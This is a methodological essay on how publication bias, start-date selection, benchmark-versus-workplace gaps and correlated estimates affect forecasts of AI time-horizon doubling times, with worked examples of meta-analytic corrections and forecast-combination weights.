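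The study documents selective disclosure but doesn't show that it made progress look faster. Private testing would have had to increase over time to have that effect, and the count of private versions covers only January to March 2025. The finding also doesn't transfer directly to time horizons, because METR runs its own tests, though developers could still train for them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a company could tune its models to them, perhaps without meaning to. Developers also have a motive, since OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest time horizon, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* But neither piece gives evidence of deliberate tuning. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* also argued that the conclusion of exponential growth rests on six years of data and on similar trends elsewhere,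 not only on the few tasks that are difficult for current models.

### Start dates and headlines

METR published its doubling times for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 together, so readers can see how much the start date matters. Selection occurs when someone looks at the chart and then quotes only the shortest or longest doubling time. Searching for a turning point also means choosing a date after seeing the data, and it produced false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

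Striking results also attract attention. In May 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus tried to calm it by pointing out that horizons at 80% success were much shorter and that Mythos was close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express describes investors studying METR's chart for signs of a slowdown or an acceleration. Fast results plausibly spread further than slow ones of equal quality, but these accounts don't compare the two. A forecaster who collects estimates from news and social media should assume some such selection and search the original publications for slower figures.

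### Errors that make progress look slower

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, better tools or more computing time. Weak elicitation makes measured horizons too short, and it makes the measured trend too slow if newer models lose more from it. The losses can be large. One model's horizon more than tripled when Lyptus tested it with a larger token limit. Poor tools may partly explain the short horizons in desktop software. According to METR, OSWorld's creators found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined.

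Dropping or capping horizons above METR's 16-hour limit also hides progress, as can the way a chart displays them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong post, criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of Opus 4.6's interval, so readers couldn't see that the data allowed for a model about a year ahead of the trend.

Public data also omit the models that developers keep for their own use. In late 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. That would shorten a doubling time by about a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic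 removed some key findings from the public version of METR's report, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence suggests faster or slower progress.

### Benchmarks compared with work inside AI companies

Measuring AI on work that people needed done anyway is the most direct way to find out what benchmarks leave out. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, has used company data to make this comparison. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to be self-sustaining, and said that better data were needed.

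OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents by how long each would have taken a person. An AI classifier then judged whether each attempt succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Google then published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI added newer figures in November.

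In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete successfully 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for mechanical scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks.

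According to the company documents, AI still does only part of the work. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, reports that AI research has not significantly accelerated end to end, although some components are becoming automated.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure task length. Naam notes that METR's task times may be up to ten times as long as an expert in the relevant field would need. Dividing by ten would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code, which suggests that this adjustment is reasonable for people working on their own systems.

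The evidence for a slower trend is weaker, because it depends on the 80% success rate. According to the November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Placing each group at its geometric midpoint and drawing METR's success curve through the two points gives these horizons:

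| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The same four percentages therefore fit both a trend close to the benchmark rates and one several times slower. The 80% horizon barely moves because the fitted curve became flatter, and that horizon is far shorter than the two-hour tasks that determine the curve. If the steepness were fixed at METR's average of 0.6, the doubling time would be 3.3 to 4.0 months at any success rate. OpenAI's results on shorter tasks are a better basis for the 80% figure than this extrapolation, but they cover only four months, from June to October, which is a short period for a trend.

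An 80% standard is also hard to meet when agents do well at some kinds of work and badly at others. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. When agents fail at certain kinds of work for reasons unrelated to length, shorter tasks won't bring the overall rate to 80%.

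The average therefore depends on what researchers delegate. If half the requests are for monitoring and half for serving code, the success rate is 52%. If monitoring falls to a quarter, the rate drops to 39% without any change in the agents. OpenAI's September report says researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays the company's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as models improved. Harder requests would make the average understate progress, but researchers may also have learned which requests agents handle well, which would make it overstate progress.

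Selection also affects the measurements, because OpenAI left out attempts whose outcome was uncertain and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Messy work probably produces more uncertain outcomes, so the true success rates may be lower than the published ones. The human times are estimates. According to TechRadar, work that appears finished can also contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

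Naam's case is therefore much stronger on the length of task AI can handle than on how fast that length is growing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting advanced AI. For a forecast about real research work, the 50% horizon of roughly two hours in OpenAI's October data is a better starting point than a benchmark horizon of 16 hours or more. At a doubling time of four months, that difference alone delays the forecast by almost a year.

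## Testing and correcting for publication bias with few estimates

Publication bias is the selection of studies by their results. Statisticians usually test and correct for it by comparing many studies. With only three to five capability trends, most standard methods either detect no bias or give answers too uncertain to use. A forecaster can instead assume how strong the selection is and calculate how far it would move the pooled estimate.

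### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Without publication bias, precise studies lie close to the average and imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides of it, so the points form a funnel. If researchers publish imprecise estimates only when those estimates show fast progress, the slow side of the funnel's base is empty.

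Egger's test checks for this asymmetry with a regression. The analyst divides each estimate yᵢ by its standard error sᵢ and fits a straight line:

yᵢ/sᵢ = a + b/sᵢ

Multiplying through by sᵢ gives yᵢ = b + a·sᵢ. So a measures how much the estimates shift as the standard errors grow, and b is the expected estimate from a study with no sampling error. If a differs significantly from zero, the funnel is asymmetric.

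The earlier pooling example treated its three doubling times, 89 days (METR), 143 days (AISI) and 173 days (Lyptus), as equally precise. That rules out Egger's test, which needs standard errors that differ. With rough standard errors of 0.20 for METR and Lyptus and 0.13 for AISI, a is −2.0 with a standard error of 6.5 (p = 0.81). Fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom, so a would have to be 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level.

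Cochrane's handbook for medical reviewers limits funnel plots to reviews with enough studies, in practice about ten or more. *A 7-Step Guideline for Qualitative Synthesis and Meta-Analysis of Observational Studies* warns that Egger's test may be unreliable with fewer than ten studies, and meaningless when all the studies have similar variances.

Even ten studies are few for detecting publication bias. Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses at each size from 5 to 100 studies, with and without publication bias. With ten studies, the five least precise all had to fall on the same side of the funnel plot before the asymmetry exceeded what chance would readily produce. Egger's test had a 50% chance of detecting bias only when the bias was extreme or there were many studies, such as more than 50. True differences between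 studies reduced its power further.

A non-significant result is therefore almost no evidence that bias is absent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of bias, and the test has a 10% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A non-significant result then lowers the probability of bias only to 49%.

The mistake can happen even with many studies. *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) re-examined a review of 50 trials of a class of cancer drugs. The reviewers had reported "no significant publication bias" because Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.23. But if trials with significant benefits had been only twice as likely to be published as the others, the corrected confidence interval for the average benefit would have included zero.

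A significant result would also be hard to interpret, because asymmetry can have other causes. One obvious cause for AI trends is acceleration. If progress has sped up, trends that start in 2024 have larger standard errors and shorter doubling times than trends that start in 2019. The funnel plot would then be asymmetric even if researchers had published every trend they measured.

### Trim-and-fill

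Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the studies missing from one side of the funnel plot. The analyst estimates how many studies are missing, removes that many of the most extreme studies from the fuller side, and recalculates the average. The analyst repeats these steps until the estimated number of missing studies stops changing, then puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each on the emptier side, and pools the whole set.

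Trim-and-fill usually estimates the number of missing studies by ranking each study by its distance from the average. An unusually high rank total on one side of the average suggests that studies are missing on the other. With three equally precise studies, the two totals are always equal, because one study is alone on its side and furthest from the average, giving it rank 3, while the other two have ranks 1 and 2. Trim-and-fill therefore leaves the pooled doubling time of 130 days unchanged, and it would do the same for any three equally precise estimates.

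The method also has problems with larger sets of estimates. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that the method can correct for bias that doesn't exist and generally fails to remove real bias.

### PET-PEESE

The precision-effect test (PET) uses the same regression as Egger's test but takes b, the estimate for a study with no sampling error, as the corrected average. A variant called PEESE replaces the standard error with its square, which makes the correction smaller for precise studies. The usual rule is to use PEESE's estimate if PET's differs significantly from zero, and PET's otherwise.

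For the three trends, PET gives a doubling time of 187 days, which is longer than any of the three estimates it is based on. Its 95% interval runs from under 20 seconds to more than 400,000 years. PEESE gives 159 days. Raising AISI's standard error from 0.13 to 0.15, a difference nobody could verify, would move PET's estimate to 220 days.

The rule for choosing between PET and PEESE doesn't work for doubling times either. The logarithm of a doubling time is zero when the doubling time is one day, if the analyst works in days, or one month, if the analyst works in months, and neither is a meaningful benchmark. An analyst could use growth rates instead, where zero means no growth, but would still have only three data points.

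*Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis with continuous outcomes* (2024) recommends PET-PEESE because it works well when studies have different variances. This advantage depends on having enough studies to fit its regression line.

### Selection models

A selection model includes the filter in the statistical model of the results. The version by Vevea and Hedges starts from the random-effects model and multiplies the probability of each result by its relative chance of publication:

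f(yᵢ) = w(pᵢ) × N(yᵢ; μ, sᵢ² + τ²) / Wᵢ

N is the normal distribution that the results would follow without selection, and pᵢ is the study's p-value. w is a step function, for example 1 for significant results and 0.25 for all others. Wᵢ is the average of w over all the results the study could have produced, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The fit finds the values of μ, τ and the steps in w that make the published results most likely.

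The simplest such model has three unknowns, and the example has three trends. Mathur and VanderWeele note that selection models may need considerably more than ten studies. When they estimated the strength of selection in published meta-analyses, they used only those with at least 40 studies, including at least three significant results in the favoured direction and at least three other results.

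Having more studies might not help with capability trends. The model estimates the filter by comparing results on either side of a significance threshold, usually the one for a difference from zero. All three growth rates in the example are at least five standard errors above zero, so there are no non-significant results to compare them with.

*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives two ways to estimate how a study's chance of publication depends on its result. One compares original studies with systematic replications, and the other uses the results collected in a meta-analysis. The method then uses those chances to correct the published estimates and their intervals. Replications of AI trends could eventually be used to estimate these chances, but there are too few today.

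The tools can disagree widely, as they did for a review of 15 studies on optimism and healthy eating. The average correlation was 0.12. Trim-and-fill left that unchanged, while Andrews and Kasy's model changed it to −0.11, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.09. Mathur and VanderWeele point out that only two of the 15 studies were non-significant or negative. When they pooled just those two, the interval ran from −0.95 to 0.92, nearly the full range of possible correlations.

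### Robust Bayesian meta-analysis

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) averages over many models so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. According to *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024), Maier and colleagues' first version had 12 models, and Bartoš and colleagues later added PET and PEESE. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes the full set of 36. The 36 models combine two options for the average effect (zero or not), two for heterogeneity (present or absent) and nine for publication bias (none, six staircase functions, PET and PEESE). Each model counts in proportion to its prior probability and to how well it predicted the data.

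RoBMA can work well with many studies. In a set of experiments on precognition, the uncorrected analysis found overwhelming evidence that people can sense the future, but the 36-model analysis found almost none. In one set of simulations in *Complete Results*, an online benchmark of correction methods, RoBMA's estimates also varied less from run to run than those of PET, PET-PEESE or the selection models.

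With three trends, the bias models would all predict the data about equally well, so their weights would stay close to the prior probabilities and the result would mostly reflect the analyst's initial assumptions about bias. The problems with zero and with significance thresholds would remain, since *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology* (2022) lists step functions that change only at fixed p-values. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) explains how to run RoBMA from a menu in a statistics program, so an analyst can easily apply it to three studies and get an official-looking answer.

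RoBMA also has trouble with p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one with the desired result. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, reports that RoBMA can do worse than no correction when results are p-hacked. This weakness matters for AI trends because choosing a trend's start date after looking at the chart is much like p-hacking.

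### Assuming a strength of selection

Mathur and VanderWeele avoid estimating the filter. They assume that favoured results are η times as likely to appear as the rest, then correct for it as a pollster corrects for an underrepresented group. Favoured results keep their usual weight, and all the others count η times as much:

μ̂(η) = Σcᵢwᵢyᵢ / Σcᵢwᵢ, with cᵢ = 1 for favoured results and η for the others

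In their method, a result is favoured if it is statistically significant and in the expected direction. As η grows without limit, the favoured results drop out, and the worst case is an ordinary meta-analysis of the remaining studies. This works with small sets of studies. Mathur applies it to eight studies of people whose blood pressure is high only at the doctor's office. Pooling all eight gives an estimated 37% increase in the rate of heart attacks and similar events, and pooling the five that weren't favoured gives an 18% increase. The intervals for both estimates include zero increase.

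Applying the method to the three AI trends requires a decision about which results are favoured. The simplest choice is the fastest one, METR's 89 days. If it was four times as likely to appear as the others, the equally weighted average of the logarithms becomes

(4.484 + 4 × 4.963 + 4 × 5.156) / 9 = 4.996

which corresponds to 148 days instead of 130. The table gives the result for other values of η.

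| How many times as likely the fastest result was to appear | Pooled doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 130 days (4.3 months) |
| 2 | 140 days (4.6 months) |
| 4 | 148 days (4.9 months) |
| 10 | 153 days (5.0 months) |
| No limit; only the two slower results count | 158 days (5.2 months) |

These shifts are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. With the half-normal prior recommended earlier, the uncorrected estimate of 130 days had an interval of 73 to 233 days. No amount of selection of this kind would lengthen the pooled doubling time to six months.

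A ratio of four is fairly severe by the standards of other sciences. Mathur and VanderWeele estimate from 58 large meta-analyses, mostly in medicine and psychology, that only 5% of meta-analyses have a ratio above 3.5. The ratio that only 5% exceed is 4.8 for top psychology journals alone and 9.9 for a database on child development. Nobody has estimated the ratio for AI trends.

The correction assumes that the fastest result is the favoured one. Some result is always the fastest, so the correction lengthens the doubling time even when there was no selection. With three unbiased estimates that vary as much as these do, a ratio of four would make the corrected doubling time about 10% too long on average.

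A rule closer to the original method would favour trends significantly faster than the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. If we treat the 207 days as exact and all the standard errors are 0.2, only METR's trend qualifies. If AISI's standard error is 0.13 instead, its trend also qualifies, and the pooled doubling time is 150 days at a ratio of four and 173 days in the worst case.

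The correction also can't distinguish selective publication from real differences between domains. The 158-day limit is the average of the two hacking trends, so someone who used it to forecast software progress would discard the only direct evidence.

The worst case is also not a strict limit, because the method assumes that the less favoured results that were published are typical of those that weren't. If slower results are less likely to be published, even the two hacking trends are faster than the typical unpublished one. Selection can also favour slow results. If the slowest result was the favoured one, a ratio of four would shorten the pooled doubling time from 130 to 118 days.

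### How pooled estimates compare with replications

The most direct way to check a meta-analysis is to repeat the experiment on a large scale. In psychology, groups of laboratories have done this with pre-registered replications. They publish the design and analysis plan before collecting data, so their results aren't selected for looking publishable.

Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, paired 15 meta-analyses with preregistered, multiple-laboratory replications on the same topics. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 pairs, and on average the effect in the meta-analysis was almost three times as large as in the replication. Three statistical corrections for bias did little to reduce the difference.

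The obvious explanation for the gap between the meta-analyses and the replications is that selection had inflated the published studies and the corrections were too weak to undo it. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) object in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* that we can't assume publication bias caused the gap when that is what we are trying to show. If the replications measured something slightly different, a correction for publication bias shouldn't remove the gap.

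They tested the explanation by applying the worst-case analysis to 13 of the 15 meta-analyses. Dropping every significant result in the expected direction reduced the average effect from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but 62% of the meta-analyses still gave a larger effect than the replication. Selection for significance can't fully explain those cases, though selection for large effects among the remaining studies could.

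Small differences in method may account for part of the gap. When two of the researchers repeated an experiment on how people learn categories, they first found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original study. After they removed several minor differences from the original design, the effect rose to 0.71. The meta-analyses also helped show which effects were large, since their estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the replications. Some meta-analyses and replications agree. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication*, for example, finds the two consistent on whether babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them.

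The factor of three shouldn't be applied to doubling times. Selecting for statistical significance inflates results most when the true effects are close to zero, as many psychological effects may be, whereas AI time horizons have clearly grown. The closest things to replications of AI trends also changed the estimates in opposite directions. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 became shorter with a larger task suite, while Lyptus's hacking study found a much longer doubling time since 2019 than Peters had. Neither was an independent, pre-registered replication.

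### Preventing selection

Because corrections work so poorly with few studies, preventing bias is more useful. A forecaster can start by writing down rules for which estimates will count before looking up the numbers. The rules should cover the domain, success rate and period, and allow only one estimate from each series of measurements. Without them, a forecaster could choose the answer by deciding which estimates to include after seeing their effect. For example, adding Holmes and Schmitt's 75-day doubling time for Project Euler problems to the three trends would lower the pooled figure from 130 to 113 days.

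Researchers who measure trends can report results for every reasonable start date and set of models. Pooling the two hacking trends with METR's doubling time since 2024, 2023 or 2019 gives 130, 148 or 169 days, respectively. Moving that one study's start date from 2024 to 2023 has the same effect on the pooled figure as a fourfold selection ratio. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend repeating an analysis with alternative choices whenever a decision could influence the result.

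Including secondary results may be an especially good defence against publication bias. Mathur and VanderWeele found that favoured results were, on average, only 1.17 times as likely to appear in meta-analyses as others (interval 0.93 to 1.47), which was less selection than they had expected. Preliminary evidence suggested that meta-analysts had reduced the bias by including results that the original papers reported but didn't emphasise. For AI trends, that means searching appendices and data files as well as headline results.

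Teams should also publish slow trends and failed measurements, as METR did for self-driving and video understanding. A forecaster can keep a list of results that probably exist but aren't public, such as the separate doubling times behind METR's 2-to-6-month range. *ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, provides a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing results in medical reviews.

A pre-registered replication of a capability trend would specify the source of the tasks, the token limit, the success rate, the treatment of horizons too long to measure, and a rule for which models to test. Researchers could register these choices before developers release the models, which would prevent them from choosing the start date or the models to suit the result.

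The drawback is having to wait for new models. If four record-setting models appeared over a year and scattered around the trend as much as METR's have, the standard error would be about 33% at a doubling time of 4.5 months. With eight models over two years, it would fall to about 13%. Testing existing models on new tasks would be quicker but give less protection, because researchers already know roughly how those models perform.

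## Choosing weights when estimates share models, tasks and methods

Until there are independent replications, forecasters have to pool overlapping estimates. For example, several sources put the recent doubling time for software near four months. METR's enlarged suite gives 4.3 months since 2023. AISI calculates 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 including Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives roughly 3.5 months for 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast of when AI will automate programming, uses 4 and 4.5 months.

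All of these figures come from METR's measurements, so they count as one study when pooled. The analysts chose different start dates, success rates and models, but a mistake in METR's task times would affect every figure.

### What the studies share

*Combining Forecasts* (2020), a review of research on averaging forecasts, reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. It suggests making them more independent by analysing different data and using different methods. Most AI trend studies use new tasks but test many of the same models with METR's method. The table compares these studies with METR's own software trend.

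| Study | Frontier models | Tasks | Human times | Calculation of horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, from METR's data | Same | Same | Same | METR's, at 80% success |
| Kwa and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Overlapping | Different | Different | METR's |
| AISI, hacking | Mostly the same | Different | Different | METR's |
| Lyptus, hacking | Overlapping | Different | Different | METR's |
| Holmes and Schmitt, Project Euler | Overlapping | Different | Different | METR's |
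| Ho and colleagues, 38 benchmarks | Overlapping | Mostly different | METR's, through the conversion | Different |

AISI's hacking trend looks like the strongest confirmation of METR's result. A separate team used different tasks, timed different experts, and found a doubling time of 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months in METR's software data. AISI cites this agreement as further evidence and describes rapid growth as consistent across the "independent data" it examined.

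The tasks are new, but AISI notes that its selection of models differs only slightly from METR's. If the few models that have set records since late 2024 happened to be unusually strong for their release dates, both estimated trends are too fast. Both teams also have few human timings for their longest tasks, so they rely partly on experts' estimates. If experts tend to overestimate how long such work takes, both studies' time horizons for the newest models are too long.

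METR now uses AISI's testing software too, but that probably matters little. On the enlarged suite, METR measured o3's horizon at 119 minutes with the new software and 116 with the old. The differences for two other models were similarly small.

Successive estimates by one team, such as those from METR's two suites, overlap even more than estimates by different teams.

### The effective number of estimates

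Suppose k estimates each have variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

An average of n independent estimates would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates, meaning the number of independent estimates that would carry as much information:

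n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Four estimates with a correlation ρ of 0.6 are equivalent to 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding more estimates with the same correlation raises this number toward a limit of 1/ρ, or about 1.7.

| Correlation | 2 estimates | 3 | 4 | 5 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
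| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that when information sources are dependent, the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low" and the value of additional sources can fall quickly. Adding a fifth estimate of the same kind to the four above would raise their effective number from 1.43 to 1.47, while adding an equally precise estimate with independent errors would raise it to 2.43.

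Nobody has measured the correlation between METR's errors and AISI's, but a rough upper limit follows from the errors estimated earlier for METR's trend since 2023. The total standard error was about 17%, of which the scatter of models contributed about 8% and the human times and choice of curve about 10%. If AISI's trend had the same total error and shared both of those parts completely, the correlation would be

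(0.08² + 0.10²) / 0.17² = 0.57

If it shared half of that variance, the correlation would be 0.28. The two studies together therefore provide about as much information as 1.3 to 1.6 independent studies.

Their close agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. If both studies measured the same trend, estimates at least as close as 4.2 and 4.7 months would occur 36% of the time with independent errors, and 52% of the time if the errors had a correlation of 0.57. Agreement can't reveal an error that affects both studies equally.

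The correlation between studies' errors depends on what the forecaster wants to estimate. Suppose three studies each have a standard error of 0.2, and their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.6. If all three measure the same trend, they carry as much information as 1.4 independent studies. If the forecaster wants the average trend across many domains and τ is 0.35, each study's error also includes the difference between its domain's trend and that average. When these differences are independent, the overall correlation falls to 0.15 and the three studies carry as much information as 2.3 independent ones. Software and hacking are probably more alike than two domains picked at random, so the equivalent number of independent studies for the METR, AISI and Lyptus trends is likely lower than 2.3.

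Shared errors also make the estimates cluster together, which misleads any method that judges uncertainty from their spread. The HKSJ interval is too narrow by a factor of

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ))

on the logarithmic scale. For the METR, AISI and Lyptus trends pooled earlier, a correlation of 0.15 would widen the interval from 55–307 days to about 45–375 days.

### The best weights for two correlated estimates

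When estimates differ in precision, equal weights are not the best in theory. Bates and Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts unequally in a 1969 paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They used past errors to weight two sets of airline-passenger forecasts and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

With weight w on the first estimate and 1 − w on the second, the variance of the combination is

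V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the lowest variance:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

For standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6, this is

w = (0.04 − 0.012) / (0.01 + 0.04 − 0.024) = 1.08

The weaker estimate therefore gets a weight of −0.08. If the precise estimate were a doubling time of 4 months and the weaker one were 6 months, the best combination would be 3.9 months, which is shorter than either.

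A negative weight makes sense when two estimates share an error that is larger in the less precise one. In the extreme case, where the errors are perfectly correlated and the less precise estimate's error is always twice the other's, weights of 2 on the more precise estimate and −1 on the less precise one are best because they cancel the error completely.

To avoid negative weights, the correlation must be below the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016, *The forecast combination puzzle*). That ratio is 0.5 in this example.

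| Correlation | Best weight on the weaker estimate | Standard error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.096 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.099 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.089 |

At correlations from 0.4 to 0.6, the weaker study adds almost nothing to the precise one, whatever its weight. A larger negative weight on the weaker study can help only if the forecaster knows the correlation well. A forecaster who assumes 0.8 when the true correlation is 0.2 gets a standard error of 0.137, compared with 0.120 from equal weights and 0.100 from the precise study alone.

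An update should replace the estimate it updates, for the same reason that the table contains a zero. If the new estimate makes full use of the old data and adds more, the covariance of the two equals the new estimate's variance. Their correlation is then exactly σ₁/σ₂, and the best weight on the old estimate is zero.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The best weights depend on variances and correlations that a forecaster has to estimate. Combinations with estimated weights often do worse than a simple average, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle.

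Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, coined the phrase "forecast combination puzzle". They used up to 73 predictors per country to forecast economic growth between 1959 and 1999. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a simple benchmark based on past growth. Combinations often beat the benchmark, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to each forecast's recent performance.

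Using estimated correlations to set weights can make a combined forecast less accurate than a simple average. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined forecasts of American economic output from four major econometric models. They estimated the best weights from the previous 20 quarters and tested them on later ones, for two measures of output and four forecast horizons. Weights based on both precision and correlations gave a larger mean squared error than the simple average in seven of the eight cases. The error was 25% larger on average across all eight cases and 60% larger in the worst. With weights based only on precision, the error was on average within about 1% of the simple average's.

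Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, trace the problem to errors in the estimated weights. In the simplest case, where those errors are independent of the forecasts, Claeskens and colleagues show that they add this to the variance of the combination:

var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

Suppose two trend estimates each have a standard error of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. Equal weights give the lowest variance, 0.032. If a forecaster estimates the weights instead, with a typical error of 0.3, the variance rises by 9%.

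Claeskens and colleagues also ran a million simulations for each of a range of settings, using 30 past observations to estimate the best weights for combining two forecasts. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated weights gave an error variance 3–4% larger than equal weights did. When one forecast was much more accurate, the estimated weights reduced the variance by up to about 15%. Most of that gain did not require estimating the correlation. In the setting with the largest gain, using only the more accurate forecast would have done nearly as well.

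The case for equal weights is strongest when no study is clearly better than the rest. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that part of the puzzle comes from weak statistical tests, which often fail to detect a real advantage for the weighted forecast, and that more efficient estimation removes the problem where it is feasible.

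*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that past accuracy becomes a worse guide when the underlying process changes. This is a particular concern for AI, where the pace of progress may have changed in 2024. Capability trends also don't come with 20 or 30 past errors, their standard errors are rough, and their correlations are guesses. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), which covers the combination of whole distributions, calls equal expected performance a plausible default under such uncertainty.

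### Averages for three to five inputs

The calculations below use the four recent trends considered earlier for a software forecast to show how much the choice of rule matters. The trends are 2.3 months (SWE-bench Verified), 2.9 (METR), 4.7 (AISI) and 5.7 (Lyptus). The assumed standard errors are 0.30, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.20, in that order, and all averages are on the logarithmic scale.

| Rule | Weights in %, in the same order | Pooled doubling time, months |
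|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 3.7 |
| Median | 0, 50, 50, 0 | 3.7 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 0, 50, 50, 0 | 3.7 |
| Inverse variance | 9, 21, 49, 21 | 4.1 |
| Inverse variance with τ = 0.35 | 19, 25, 30, 25 | 3.8 |
| Halfway between inverse variance and equal weights | 17, 23, 37, 23 | 3.9 |
| Best weights if every correlation is 0.6 | −15, 10, 96, 10 | 5.1 |

The first six rules differ by only about 13%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the average. The "best" weights stand out because they give AISI 96% of the weight, based on an assumed standard error of 0.13 that is probably too low. Raising it to 0.20 would cut AISI's weight to 38%, so this rule depends too heavily on a rough number to be suitable here.

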